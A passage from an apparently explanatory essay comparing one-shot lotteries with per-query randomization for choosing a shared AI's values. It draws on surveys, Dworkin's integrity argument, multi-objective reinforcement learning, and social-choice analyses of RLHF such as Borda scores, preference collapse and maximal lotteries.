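These were students answering hypothetical questions about single choices, so the results provide little direct evidence about mixtures. They do suggest that a one-shot lottery would meet more resistance than a mixture, because one draw decides everything, whereas the stakes of a single answer are usually small. They also suggest caution about surveys, since someone who agrees that everyone should have an equal chance of shaping an AI may still object when faced with an actual draw. Keren and Teigen cite a Swiss survey on where to put nuclear waste,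 a collective decision with lasting consequences, in which only 26% of respondents found a lottery acceptable. Respondents preferred methods such as negotiation, a decision by parliament or even a decision by foreign experts.

The evidence about AI itself is thinner. Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 1,000 Americans rated five ways of choosing the instructions for a very capable AI. They disliked letting the company decide, especially when asked which AI they would trust. Following the users' values did well for a personal assistant but badly for an AI that advised the government. The option that did best across all the cases had the AI consider many possible outcomes and do what it believed was best for society. None of the five options was a lottery. Like the Swiss respondents' favorites, this one relies on judgment instead of chance. But the questions described the AI as extremely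 wise, which must have made its judgment more appealing.

### The pressure to draw again

Even people who sincerely want equal chances may want to change the arrangement once they know more about the result. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin et al., 2020) describes a lottery with 20 tickets, one of which will win a prize. Household A already holds the ten red tickets, and someone has to divide the ten blue ones between households A and B. Most people give all ten to B, so that each household has a 50% chance. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to move five blue tickets from B to A, so that the chances are equal again.

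Together the two decisions favor A, though each looks fair. Half the time a red ticket wins and A gets the prize. The other half, a blue ticket wins, and A now has an even chance of holding it. A's chance was therefore 75% from the start.

In the experiment itself, university students divided ten numbered tickets between two poor Kenyan families, after a computer had divided another ten. The family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation. The students could later revise their division if they learned that the winner was one of their own ten tickets. In 44.3% of cases they first equalized the overall chances and then switched to five tickets each. In only 17.2% did they equalize the chances at first and leave them alone. (These are shares of decisions, since each student made several.)

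Andreoni and colleagues then let another 72 students give up the opportunity to revise. The students chose to commit 40.6% of the time and to stay flexible 30.2% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care. The researchers warn that the first figure, which would favor binding lotteries, probably overstates the desire to be bound. Students who had never revised a decision chose commitment more than 65% of the time, and many of them may only have wanted to avoid entering their choice twice. Those who had always switched chose flexibility more than half the time and commitment 17% of the time. When the researchers asked a further 46 students to write their instructions in advance, 57% of the instructions were to split the tickets evenly if one of them won. Many people therefore seem to plan the switch rather than regard it as a lapse.

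The students had nothing to gain or lose, but the losers of a one-shot lottery over an AI's values would have a great deal at stake. Nearly all of the AI's answers would still be to come, so there would also be plenty left to divide. Calls for a new draw would come from both the losers and fair-minded bystanders.

A majority that can keep ordering new draws always wins eventually, and even one redraw greatly reduces the minority's chance. If 80 principals favor plain answers and 20 favor refusals, a developer who redraws once when refusals win cuts the minority's chance from 1 in 5 to 1 in 25. A minority that expects this has little reason to accept the lottery. For the draw to be fair, somebody must be able to enforce it against most of the people it affects, which is an odd requirement for a procedure meant to provide legitimacy.

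Per-query randomization gives people less to reopen, because no single draw matters much. They are more likely to contest the probabilities. The 80 might accept that some answers will be refusals and campaign to lower the share from 20% to 10%. That would be ordinary politics, and the minority could at least argue its case again the following year.

### Consent, newcomers and mistakes

A permanent draw would be easier to defend if all 100 principals had freely agreed to it, because a loser couldn't then say that the others had imposed a gamble on her. But principals who regard some answers as absolutely forbidden may refuse to gamble at all. Consent also binds only those who gave it, and a shared AI affects children, newcomers and people not yet born, none of whom had a ballot. Per-query randomization can give them a say as they arrive, but it doesn't get their consent either, and using the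 AI is weak evidence of consent if there is no good alternative.

Suppose 100 new principals join the original 100, and 60 of the newcomers want refusals. Under per-query randomization, if the developer adds their ballots, the share of refusals rises from 20% to 40%. After a one-shot lottery, the share stays at 0% or 100%, whatever the newcomers think. Amar considered this gradual adjustment an advantage of lottery voting in elections. A growing group would win a district's seat more often as it grew, instead of never winning until it reached 51% and then always winning.

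The permanent draw has a similar problem with mistakes. If the winning policy proves harmful, or new medical evidence undermines the reasons for it, Amar's point about the folly of banning reconsideration applies fully, because the ban would last for the AI's lifetime. But losers could also use a power to set aside harmful results against results they merely dislike. Saunders suggests two safeguards. Courts could rule out policies that violate people's rights, as they do under majority rule, so that the draw includes only acceptable options. Voters could also decide, in a separate vote held at the same time, how long the winning policy should be safe from challenge, whereas a one-shot lottery in effect protects it permanently. They would vote before knowing who had won, so each would have to weigh the risk of being stuck with a policy she disliked against the protection she would want for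 her own.

Correcting a mixture is less drastic. If refusals proved harmful, the developer could drop them and divide their share between the other two policies, leaving about 56% plain answers and 44% answers with a warning. Only the 20 people who wanted refusals would lose their say. But a mixture soon puts even a rare and dangerous policy into effect, as with the confidential document, so screening the ballots beforehand is more urgent when the AI draws a policy for every answer.

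### Checking the draw

A one-shot lottery can be held in public, with observers from every side inspecting the ballots, watching the drum turn and reading the name drawn. They need to do this only once, but they have to catch any rigging then, because they can tell almost nothing from the result about whether the draw was fair.

Nobody can watch the millions of draws in per-query randomization, but outsiders can count the answers. A user can't tell from one refusal whether the draw was fair. If the AI is supposed to refuse 20% of the time and the developer has secretly lowered this to 19%, an auditor would need roughly 12,500 answers to have a good chance of noticing. Cheating would be much harder to detect if the developer interfered only with the few questions that mattered most. To help auditors catch this, the developer could generate the random numbers in advance, lodge a sealed copy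 with an outside body, and open it later so that auditors could compare the numbers with the answers.

That remedy requires an actual draw. A single compiled model involves no draw, so nobody could show a ballot to a user who complained. Saunders argues that people may have reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a natural one they suspect of bias. For the same reason, a separate and visible draw may be worth the extra resources, even where the compiled model would give everyone the same expected welfare.

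### What to tell the person who got a refusal

Chance can be a very poor explanation for a decision, as two court cases show. Keren and Teigen mention a Michigan judge who flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The state's supreme court reprimanded the judge for it. A New York judge was censured for using a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. Critics objected that the judge had no reason for the sentence, not that the sentence was wrong.

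After a one-shot lottery, the AI could give a user the winning side's reasons, for example that long fasts are dangerous and that an AI shouldn't help with them. It could add that this policy won a fair draw and applies to everyone. She may disagree, but she has a reason to consider and knows that nobody singled her out. Under per-query randomization, the AI could give the same reason for refusing her, but she might know that it helped somebody else with the same request a minute earlier. The danger of fasting doesn't explain that difference. The AI refused her because people disagree and her question happened to fall in the minority's share.

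That explanation resembles what a radio station might tell a listener who dislikes the current song, and it would probably satisfy someone who uses the AI every day. It is much less satisfying to someone with a single urgent question, who won't be there when her side's turn comes. A separate objection is that an AI shouldn't treat like cases differently at all, and this applies even if users never find out.

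### Who gets a ballot

Under either method, someone must still decide who the principals are. In Amar's elections this is simple, because every voter goes into the draw. An AI's developer has to choose whom to ask, and the people who volunteer to rate its answers are rarely a cross-section of the public.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct this with a method used to select citizens' assemblies. They started from a pool of people who had rated language model responses, and set quotas so that a panel of 145 would match the US adult population in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Many panels could meet these quotas, so they chose among them by a lottery designed to make the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible.

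The researchers then trained some models on the ratings of a single panel drawn by lottery, and others on everybody's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of selection. The two training objectives are equal on average, so the comparison resembles the one between a one-shot lottery and per-query randomization, except that the lottery picks a whole panel and the weighted ratings are combined in training instead of being drawn separately for each query. The researchers compared the models' behavior with 75 principles that a representative panel of Americans had produced. Models trained on the single panel matched the principles best, followed by those trained on the weighted ratings and then those trained on the whole pool without weights.

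The main experiments used only one drawn panel, and another draw might have done worse, so they don't show that one draw beats a mixture. But the result does suggest that the choice of people affects an AI's behavior, so it matters who makes that choice. Sana and colleagues set no quota for political opinion and didn't require the raters to live in the United States, so the panel that stood in for American adults included people from other countries. A principal who lost under either method could reasonably ask who decided that religion should count and that politics and residence should not, and the developer couldn't answer that a lottery had decided it.

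## Does a fresh draw for every answer make the AI incoherent?

A fresh draw for every answer can make an AI incoherent in three ways. The AI can treat like cases differently, spoil a long task by mixing steps from incompatible plans, and behave in ways that no single set of values explains. Spoiled tasks are a loss for everybody, but drawing once per task prevents them. Whether the other two are defects depends on disputed questions about fairness, though unpredictable answers are a drawback for users either way.

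### Like cases, different answers

Suppose 45 of the 100 principals want plain answers, 35 want warnings and 20 want refusals. With a fresh draw for every answer, two users who ask the same question will get different kinds of answer about 64% of the time. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against compromises of this sort in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined a public evenly divided over abortion, and a legislature that allows abortions for women born in odd-numbered years and forbids them for women born in even ones. Dworkin called such laws "checkerboard" statutes and expected most people to find them offensive.

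It is hard to say why. Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, describes how Dworkin ruled out the obvious explanations. Fairness favors the statute, because each side gets its way in proportion to its numbers. Justice doesn't rule it out, because each side should think it better than total defeat, just as rescuing some of a tyrant's prisoners is better than rescuing none. Dworkin also rejected the explanation that legislators shouldn't vote for something they believe is unjust, because he thought people would still object if a computer programmed with opinion polls had produced the law without any legislator's vote.

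He concluded that the objection must come from a further value, which he called *integrity*. It requires a government to "speak with one voice" and to extend to everyone the principles it applies to some. To defend the abortion statute, a government would have to rely on a principle to justify half of it and reject that principle to justify the other half.

Dworkin's computer closely resembles a shared AI that draws a ballot for every answer. The developer might justify a plain answer about fasting by saying that adults may take risks with their own health, but it would have to deny this to justify the next refusal. A one-shot lottery passes Dworkin's test because the AI applies one principal's views to everyone.

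It is less clear that an AI has to pass the test. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, reconstructs Dworkin's defense of integrity as a long chain of conditions. Roughly, a state may legitimately use force only in a community whose members treat the principles behind past decisions as a guide to new ones. Waldron finds the argument neither clear nor compelling, and points out that Dworkin said less and less about it over the next 25 years. The argument is also about force, so it applies more directly to an AI that helps a government decide who gets a permit than to one that declines to explain a fast, which isn't coercion.

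### Is inconsistency itself the problem?

Peters argues that inconsistency offends people only because it is a sign of injustice. He defines justice as treating each person according to all the relevant considerations and no others. A woman's year of birth has nothing to do with whether she should be able to have an abortion, so the statute treats every woman unjustly, including those who get the right result. Peters adds that most people would object much less if the government handed out hunting licenses at random, and would see nothing morally wrong in painting the White House two shades of white. These examples support his view but don't settle the question, since Dworkin could answer that integrity matters more where the principle at stake matters more.

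Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, also thinks that justice explains the objection, and argues that integrity may not rule out checkerboard laws. A government could defend them on the single principle that it should minimize the number of injustices. A developer could similarly say that its AI applies one principle to everybody, that each view governs its proportional share of the answers. If such a principle satisfies integrity, then integrity forbids very little. Westmoreland does not endorse minimizing injustices, which could require convicting an innocent person to prevent several worse wrongs.

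We can also judge a checkerboard by asking whether people would choose it before they knew the issue or which side they would take. Peters supposes that opinion will split 60 to 40 and that the majority is as likely to be wrong as right. If the majority always wins, justice is done in every case or in none, which averages half. A checkerboard does justice in 60% of cases or in 40%, which also averages half. People who care only about the expected number of just results therefore have no reason to prefer either. People who thought the majority more likely to be right than wrong would choose majority rule, and people who disliked risk would choose the checkerboard.

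A one-shot lottery and per-query randomization each follow the majority with probability 0.6 on any given answer. They therefore have the same expected number of just results, however likely the majority is to be right.

Peters reaches a different conclusion when justice depends on reasons as well as results. He then gives every checkerboard a score of zero, because even the people who get the right result get it for an irrelevant reason. But this stricter standard also counts against the one-shot lottery. Drawing somebody's ballot at random gives no reason to think her policy is right, so an AI that ended up with the right policy would have it by luck.

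### A random number or a birthday?

A random split is fairer than a split by birth year in one respect, because everyone faces the same chance and the designer can't pick a trait that favors their friends. Peters considers a lottery that gives each woman a 50% chance of being allowed an abortion. He writes that whether it treats women alike depends on whether "treatment" means the chance or the result. They all get the same chance, but the results divide them as arbitrarily as their birthdays would. He thinks the lottery is unjust on either reading, though he accepts random methods for distributing scarce things such as radio frequencies or exemptions from military service.

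An AI's answers are not scarce in this way, since an AI that could give one person a plain answer could give everyone one. Control over the AI's policy is scarce, but only the principals compete for it. Scarcity can therefore justify a lottery among principals, but it doesn't explain why two users with the same question should get different answers.

A split by birth year has a practical advantage, because users can predict their answers and can't change them by asking again. But the same people lose every time. Someone born in an even-numbered year would lose on fasting and on every other question the developer settled by birth year. Neither method would satisfy Dworkin, since both apply a principle to one person and deny it to the next.

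A policy can treat people differently without being a checkerboard. Peters's example is a law that allows abortion only to save the mother's life, which weighs two considerations in the same way for everyone. An AI that explained fasting to healthy adults but refused people with eating disorders would also be applying one principle to different cases. Peters objects more to compromises that treat everyone the same, such as a law that allows each woman one abortion. If half the public thinks abortion is always wrong and half thinks it is always permissible, nobody believes that this law is right. The policy of always giving a warning doesn't have this problem, because 35 of the 100 principals favor warnings for their own sake.

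### Long tasks need one plan

Suppose a user asks a shared AI to build the software for an online forum. Half the principals want a forum that checks every post before publishing it, and the other half want one that publishes everything and acts on complaints. Either system takes five steps to build, and parts from one don't work with parts from the other. Each side values its own system at 1 and anything else at 0.

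With one draw for the whole task, each side gets its system with probability 1/2. With a draw at every step, a side must win five times in a row, which has probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The AI would produce a broken forum 15 times out of 16, and the expected value for each side would fall from 0.5 to about 0.03. For a task with *k* steps, the probability is (1/2)ᵏ, which is about one in a million when *k* is 20. Drawing at each step would be better only if both sides valued a mixed system at more than half as much as their own, and no such system exists here.

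Drawing at each step also gives larger groups much more than their share. The next table shows what would happen if the groups of 45, 35 and 20 each wanted their own five-step plan.

| Group | Gets its plan with one draw per task | Gets its plan with a draw per step | Share of all the plans that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 principals | 45% | 1.85% | 77% |
| 35 principals | 35% | 0.53% | 22% |
| 20 principals | 20% | 0.03% | 1% |

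These figures assume that the AI always takes the step the drawn principal's own plan calls for. It could instead do what she would want, given the work already done. If she thinks the other side's forum is better than a broken one, she will want the AI to finish it, and the first draw in effect settles the whole task. But if she thinks the other forum is worse than nothing, she will want the AI to wreck it, which takes only one step. If two equal sides both feel this way, the plan chosen by the first draw survives only if the same side wins the other four draws, which happens one time in 16.

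None of this is a reason to prefer a one-shot lottery to one draw per task. Wojtowicz and colleagues add up welfare over separate queries, and their equivalence applies again if each query is a whole task. It fails only when the developer treats each step of a plan as a separate query.

### Drawing once per episode

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, already distinguish the two kinds of draw. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) calls them *episodic mixtures*, which pick one policy at the start of each complete run of a task (an episode) and keep it to the end, and *step mixtures*, which pick again after one or more steps.

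Episodic mixtures are useful when a task has several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), which credits the idea to a 2009 paper by the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and three co-authors, describes a choice among three actions. The first earns 3 points on one objective and none on the other, the second does the reverse, and the third earns 1 point on each. Flipping a fair coin between the first two earns an average of 1.5 points on each objective, more than the third action earns. According to the survey, however, mixing two extreme policies is wasteful when some policy between them does better than their average. This is the case for the 100 principals, who are all better off with a warning every time than with a mixture of plain answers and refusals.

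In the survey's example each action is independent, so a new draw at every step would earn the same average. It would do much worse in a task like building the forum, where the steps depend on one another.

Step mixtures do help when every run must meet a minimum standard. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) studies programs that must keep their expected reward above a threshold while they learn. An episodic mixture can meet the threshold on average and still draw a policy that falls below it for a whole episode. The paper's step mixture is more cautious.

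Even with one draw per task, people may disagree about whether to mix at all. Let R be the scores that a run earns on each objective, and let *u* be how much a person values a set of scores. She may care about *u*(E[R]), the value of the average result, or E[*u*(R)], the average value of the results. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), the first suits someone who will use a policy many times and cares about the average, while the second suits someone who cares about a single run. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) illustrates the second case with a patient who may have only one chance to choose a treatment. If *u* is linear, the two measures are equal.

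*AETDICE* (2026) gives an example in which they differ. A person values two scores by the sum of their logarithms, so she dislikes a very low score on either. The results are consistent with two extreme policies, one scoring 9 and 1 and the other 1 and 9, and a compromise policy scoring 4 on both.

| Policy | Value of the average result | Average value of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one of the extremes for each run | log 25 | log 9 |
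| Always compromise | log 16 | log 16 |
| Always follow the same extreme | log 9 | log 9 |

Across a thousand tasks, a fresh draw for each averages about 5 and 5, so a principal who judges the AI's whole record prefers the draws. A user with a single task gets either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, and would rather have the compromise. A one-shot lottery between the extremes ends up in the bottom row whichever policy wins. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* suggests that tossing a coin may be inappropriate for some tasks, such as deciding a patient's treatment.

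### Can one set of values explain a mixture?

In expected-utility theory, a rational chooser ranks uncertain prospects by the average value of their outcomes. Such a chooser never gains by tossing a coin to decide between options, because the value of the toss is an average of the options' values and can't exceed the best of them. The same holds in reinforcement learning with a single objective, where some policy that always takes the same action in the same situation achieves the best possible result.

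A mixture can therefore be optimal only if the answers in it are tied, and the AI doesn't treat them as tied. Suppose the developer makes the warnings slightly clearer. A chooser who had valued the three kinds of answer equally would now give a warning every time. Random dictatorship would still give one 35% of the time, unless the improvement changed somebody's first choice. So no fixed ranking of individual answers explains what the AI does.

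But the theory doesn't specify what has to be ranked. Someone could rank the AI's possible overall records and think the best is 45% plain answers, 35% warnings and 20% refusals. It can also be coherent to treat the same situation differently. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a chooser who wants the lower of two totals to be as high as possible. If the totals so far are 5 and 0, she should add 0 and 5 rather than 4 and 4, but if they are 3 and 3, she should add 4 and 4.

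Caring about the shares is still no reason to prefer a draw to a rota, which would produce exactly 450, 350 and 200 answers out of every thousand. The draw needs another justification, such as the risk that users could learn the rota and wait for the answer they wanted, or Diamond's view that fair chances matter in themselves.

The values behind a mixture can also be unified by their source rather than their content. Levenbook (1986) notes in *The Sustained Dworkin* that a theory of democracy could unify a country's laws simply because they all came from the same legitimate procedure. Dworkin had a stricter standard, that laws should express a single vision of justice. Per-query randomization meets the weaker standard, because every answer comes from a fair draw among the same principals, but it doesn't meet Dworkin's.

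Removing chance would not guarantee coherence either. Suppose three principals vote on each query. The first values a warning at +1 and a dosage table at −2, the second values a warning at −2 and a table at +1, and the third values each at +1. A majority votes to add a warning when that is the only question, and the same is true of a table. But when the choice is both or neither, a majority votes for neither. No single set of weights on the two features gives all three results. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this kind of voting is strategyproof in their model, and it treats identical queries identically, so it is a serious alternative to a lottery.

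Their compiled model is an exception. It responds at random but has one set of weights, so it behaves exactly like a single person who leans toward candor and often chooses inconsistently. It can do this because it departs from the principals' proportions on particular kinds of query.

Incoherence does more obvious harm when the AI can undo its own work. Suppose the AI manages a setting on the forum, each change costs the owner $1, and the AI draws between two equally popular views every day. Over 100 days it will change the setting about 50 times. Each change looks worthwhile under the view drawn that day, but the owner pays about $50 to give each side its preferred setting about half the time, which a single change on day 51 would have done for $1.

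### What unpredictability costs users

After a one-shot lottery, someone who has seen the AI answer a question knows how it will treat that question next time. Under the mixture, her best guess is that it will answer plainly, and she will be right 45% of the time. Peters rejects consistency as an end in itself but accepts the practical reasons for it, such as letting people plan and rely on earlier decisions. A programmer whose software sends questions to the AI would have to prepare for all three kinds of answer, and a teacher who tried a question before class couldn't count on her students getting the same reply.

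A fresh draw for every answer also makes testing harder. If one principal in 100 wants a dangerous answer, a tester would have to ask the same question about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. When a user reports a strange answer, the developer may be unable to reproduce it and may not know whether it came from a fault or a principal's sincere view.

These costs vary with the subject. According to Westmoreland, Dworkin thought certainty was important for rules of the road but relatively unimportant where fundamental rights are at stake. For an AI, the equivalent of a rule of the road might be whether it writes the day or the month first. Nearly everyone would prefer either order, used consistently, to a fair mixture of the two. But on a deep moral disagreement, a minority might gladly accept some unpredictability if a share of the answers reflected its view.

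### As coherent as the person drawn

A one-shot lottery makes the AI as coherent as the person drawn, which may be a considerable benefit. If she weighs candor against caution the same way in medicine, law and finance, users can learn from a few examples what to expect, and every long task follows a plan that one person would endorse.

But no principal can state her view on every question, so the developer has to extrapolate from the judgments she reported. The difficulty Levenbook raised for Dworkin, that several incompatible sets of principles may justify the same past decisions, applies here too. A principal who wants the AI to refuse questions about ten-day fasts may oppose all advice on risking one's health, or only advice that could worsen an eating disorder. Her judgment about fasting fits both views, but they imply different answers to a question about climbing without ropes. Some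 of the AI's apparent coherence would then come from the developer's guesses.

A consistent AI also repeats its mistakes. Peters describes how one wrong court decision grows into a line of cases if later courts follow it. Courts can at least overrule a clear error, and Peters quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "No mans error becomes his own Law". A strict one-shot lottery applies one person's errors to every user. Like Amar's eccentric governor, an eccentric view is unlikely to win the draw, but if it does, nobody else's view tempers it in any answer.

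Suppose each principal is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. Either method gives a wrong answer 10% of the time on average. If the AI draws a new principal for each answer, a user who asks three times and goes with the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and if the answers disagree, she knows to check. With a one-shot lottery, the second and third answers would repeat the first.

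## Do today's language models already behave like a lottery over people's views?

Today's language models behave only partly like a lottery over people's views. A model chooses its words at random, and one step of its training would, by itself, make it give each side's answer about as often as people prefer it. But developers also train models to earn high scores, which can make the view of a modest majority appear in nearly all of the answers. Models trained this way are also bad at sampling in proportions they can state correctly, so a developer can't get a proportional mixture just by asking for one.

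### The people who wrote the text

Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote the text, each weighted by how much they wrote. If each of the 20 principals who want refusals had written ten times as much about fasting as each of the other 80, about 71% of the answers would be refusals.

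The comparison is loose, because people write things they don't believe, and someone who writes an article about fasting isn't voting on how an AI should answer. But pretrained models do seem to match human behavior better than versions that developers have trained further. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared pairs of such models, and the pretrained one came closer to people's behavior in almost every pair. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from one generation to the next. Greater certainty alone doesn't explain the gap, because a model that only became surer of the most common human answer would still pick that answer as accurately as before.

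### From comparisons to scores

The further training, or *post-training*, often uses human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard steps in a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. People known as labelers compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From their choices, the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each response *y* a score r(y). The fit brings σ(r(y) − r(y′)) as close as possible to the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′*, where σ is the logistic function again. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If this works perfectly, the probability of each response is proportional to

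π₀(y) × exp(β r(y))

Here π₀(y) is the response's probability before this last step, and β sets how strongly the training favors high scores. If β is zero, the probabilities don't change, and if β is very large, the model almost always gives the highest-scoring response.

The reward model gives each response a single score for everybody. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this method treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. When people hold different values, fitting the scores combines their preferences as an election would, using a voting rule that nobody chose.

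### Two theorems from one calculation

According to Proposition 4 of Wojtowicz and colleagues, training on pooled labels already has the same overall effect as per-query randomization, in which a procedure draws a labeler for each query and gives the response she picks. This holds if the AI meets the same mix of queries in use as in training. By their Corollary 1, the procedure is a random dictatorship if labelers always pick the response they prefer and each has the same weight on every query. Someone who labels more of the medical queries than the legal ones has more influence over medicine, but still can't gain by lying.

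Real labelers are less reliable. In the model, a labeler who values one response 2 units more than the other picks it only 88% of the time. She would get more of what she wants by always picking it, so honest but noisy labeling is no longer her best strategy.

A theorem that Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied to human feedback seems to contradict this. It shows that the reward model ranks responses by their *Borda scores*. A response earns a point each time a voter prefers it to another response, and its Borda score is the total. An AI that seeks the highest score should therefore settle on a single answer, the Borda winner. (Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on tournament results.)

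Both theorems use the fact that the fit is best when the fitted probabilities match the observed choices, on average over the comparisons. If 80 of 100 labelers prefer a plain answer to a refusal, the gap between the two scores is 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the AI gives each response with its fitted probability, so it answers plainly 80% of the time. The Borda theorem concerns only which score is higher, and an AI that always picks the higher-scoring response answers plainly every time.

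Real training falls between the two, depending on β. The table shows how often a model gives the more popular of two responses if both were equally likely before the last step.

| People who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

With β = 1 the shares are proportional, but nothing in the method makes β equal to 1. The shares also depend on how often the model gave each kind of answer before this step. If it gave plain answers 95% of the time, even β = 1 would raise that to almost 99%, leaving the minority about 1%.

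*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this loss of minority answers *preference collapse*. Without a penalty to restrain the training, the model gives only the majority's answer. The paper proposes a different penalty that would make the model's probabilities match those implied by the reward model. It would need to apply only to questions without a single correct answer.

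Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects remove the minority view even earlier, by reducing the labels for each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the scores. An 80 to 20 split then enters the data as a unanimous choice, and no value of β can recover the original split.

### Red, green and blue

The Borda count can also pick an answer that most people would vote against. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red earns 7 points, because all five prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue. Blue earns 6 and green earns 2. A model that seeks the highest score will say red, although three of the five like blue best.

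Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. Nobody's first choice is green, yet including it changes the winner.

The same thing can happen with the 100 principals, of whom 45 rank the policies A (plain answer), B (warning), C (refusal), while 35 rank them B, A, C and 20 rank them C, B, A. Policy B has the highest Borda score, with 135 points to 125 for A and 40 for C. Suppose policy D is then added, a copy of the plain answer full of typing errors that everyone ranks just below A. A now wins with 225 points to B's 190, because all 100 principals prefer A to D but only 55 prefer B to D.

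Adding paraphrases to the comparisons can change the scores, which is a practical worry because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe this problem and a proposed correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The developer would still have to decide which responses count as similar.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training models to follow a *maximal lottery* instead. Imagine a contest between two policies, π and π′. Each produces a response, and a randomly chosen person picks the one she prefers. Let P(a ≻ b) be the share of people who prefer response *a* to response *b*, and P(a ∼ b) the share who are indifferent. Then π wins with probability

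Σ π(a) [P(a ≻ b) + ½ P(a ∼ b)] π′(b)

where the sum runs over every pair of responses. The maximal lottery is the π that does best against its most dangerous opponent, so it wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Halpern and colleagues call such a response a *Condorcet winner*. In the five-person example, blue is the Condorcet winner whether or not green is an option. The maximal lottery picks at random only when no response beats all the others. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 2 to 1, and the maximal lottery gives each color a third of the answers. Random dictatorship would do the same here, because each color is one person's favorite.

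The two rules differ on the fasting question. Policy B beats both A and C in a majority vote, so a maximal lottery always adds a warning, even if the AI draws again for every answer. Randomizing each answer therefore doesn't guarantee proportional shares. The next table compares several procedures. It assumes that labelers compare every pair of policies equally often and that all three policies are equally likely before the final step of training.

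| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a principal and follow her first choice | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Draw two policies, then a principal to choose between them | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| Train on the scores with β = 1 | 41% | 48% | 11% |
| Train on the scores with β = 10 | 18% | 82% | almost 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second row shows what Proposition 4 implies if each query offers two of the three policies at random. The result still isn't the proportional mixture, because people's second choices now count. Refusals get 13% instead of 20% because they are on offer only two thirds of the time. So with more than two possible answers, a model that randomizes can give the 20 less than their share even without an extra push toward high scores.

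In this example the maximal lottery finds the compromise that random dictatorship misses. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that no rule based on one anonymous comparison per person has a much lower worst-case welfare loss than the maximal lottery. They measure welfare loss as the best possible welfare divided by the welfare a rule achieves. Training on scores without a penalty can do at least about twice as badly when people reliably pick what they value more.

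Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof, though. Suppose 44 of the 45 who want plain answers find warnings patronizing and rank them last. The 45th still values a plain answer at 1, a warning at 0.9 and a refusal at 0. If she reports her ranking honestly, the majorities form a cycle and the maximal lottery gives about 29% plain answers, 61% warnings and 10% refusals, which is worth 0.837 to her. If she pretends to rank warnings last, the shares become 30%, 60% and 10%, and the lottery is worth 0.84 to her.

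Minorities may also object. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) considers two groups of almost equal size who want opposite answers. A model trained with ordinary feedback training always gives the answer that the slightly larger group wants, and so does one trained with *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method closely related to maximal lotteries. If a few people changed their minds, the model would always give the opposite answer. The paper argues that each group's share of the answers should reflect its share of the population.

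### Training a model to play against itself

In Nash learning, the developer trains a policy to win the contest described above as often as possible against its own earlier versions, without using the scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this leads to the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick each with equal probability. As in ordinary feedback training, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes the result somewhat.

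Researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model from Google, by asking it for its favorite color. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons from made-up voters. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model in the usual way and another by self-play.

| Made-up voters | Ordinary feedback training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, red and blue only | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
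| The same five people, with green added | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | Always green | About a third each |

These results match the theory, but the test was easy. The answer was a single word, the ordinary training had no penalty to keep the model near its starting point, and self-play used the true shares of voters from the data. The researchers also encouraged exploration during self-play and made a tenth of each training batch an even mix of the three colors. These steps could have helped produce the even split in the last row, although they didn't stop the model from settling on blue in the other two rows.

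The three colors in the last row are tied, so small accidents of training determined that the model would always answer green. This resembles a one-shot lottery, except that nobody planned the draw, set the odds or could check it. Where opinion is almost evenly divided, a developer who trains a model hard for high scores may be running such a lottery without knowing it.

### How much variety survives training

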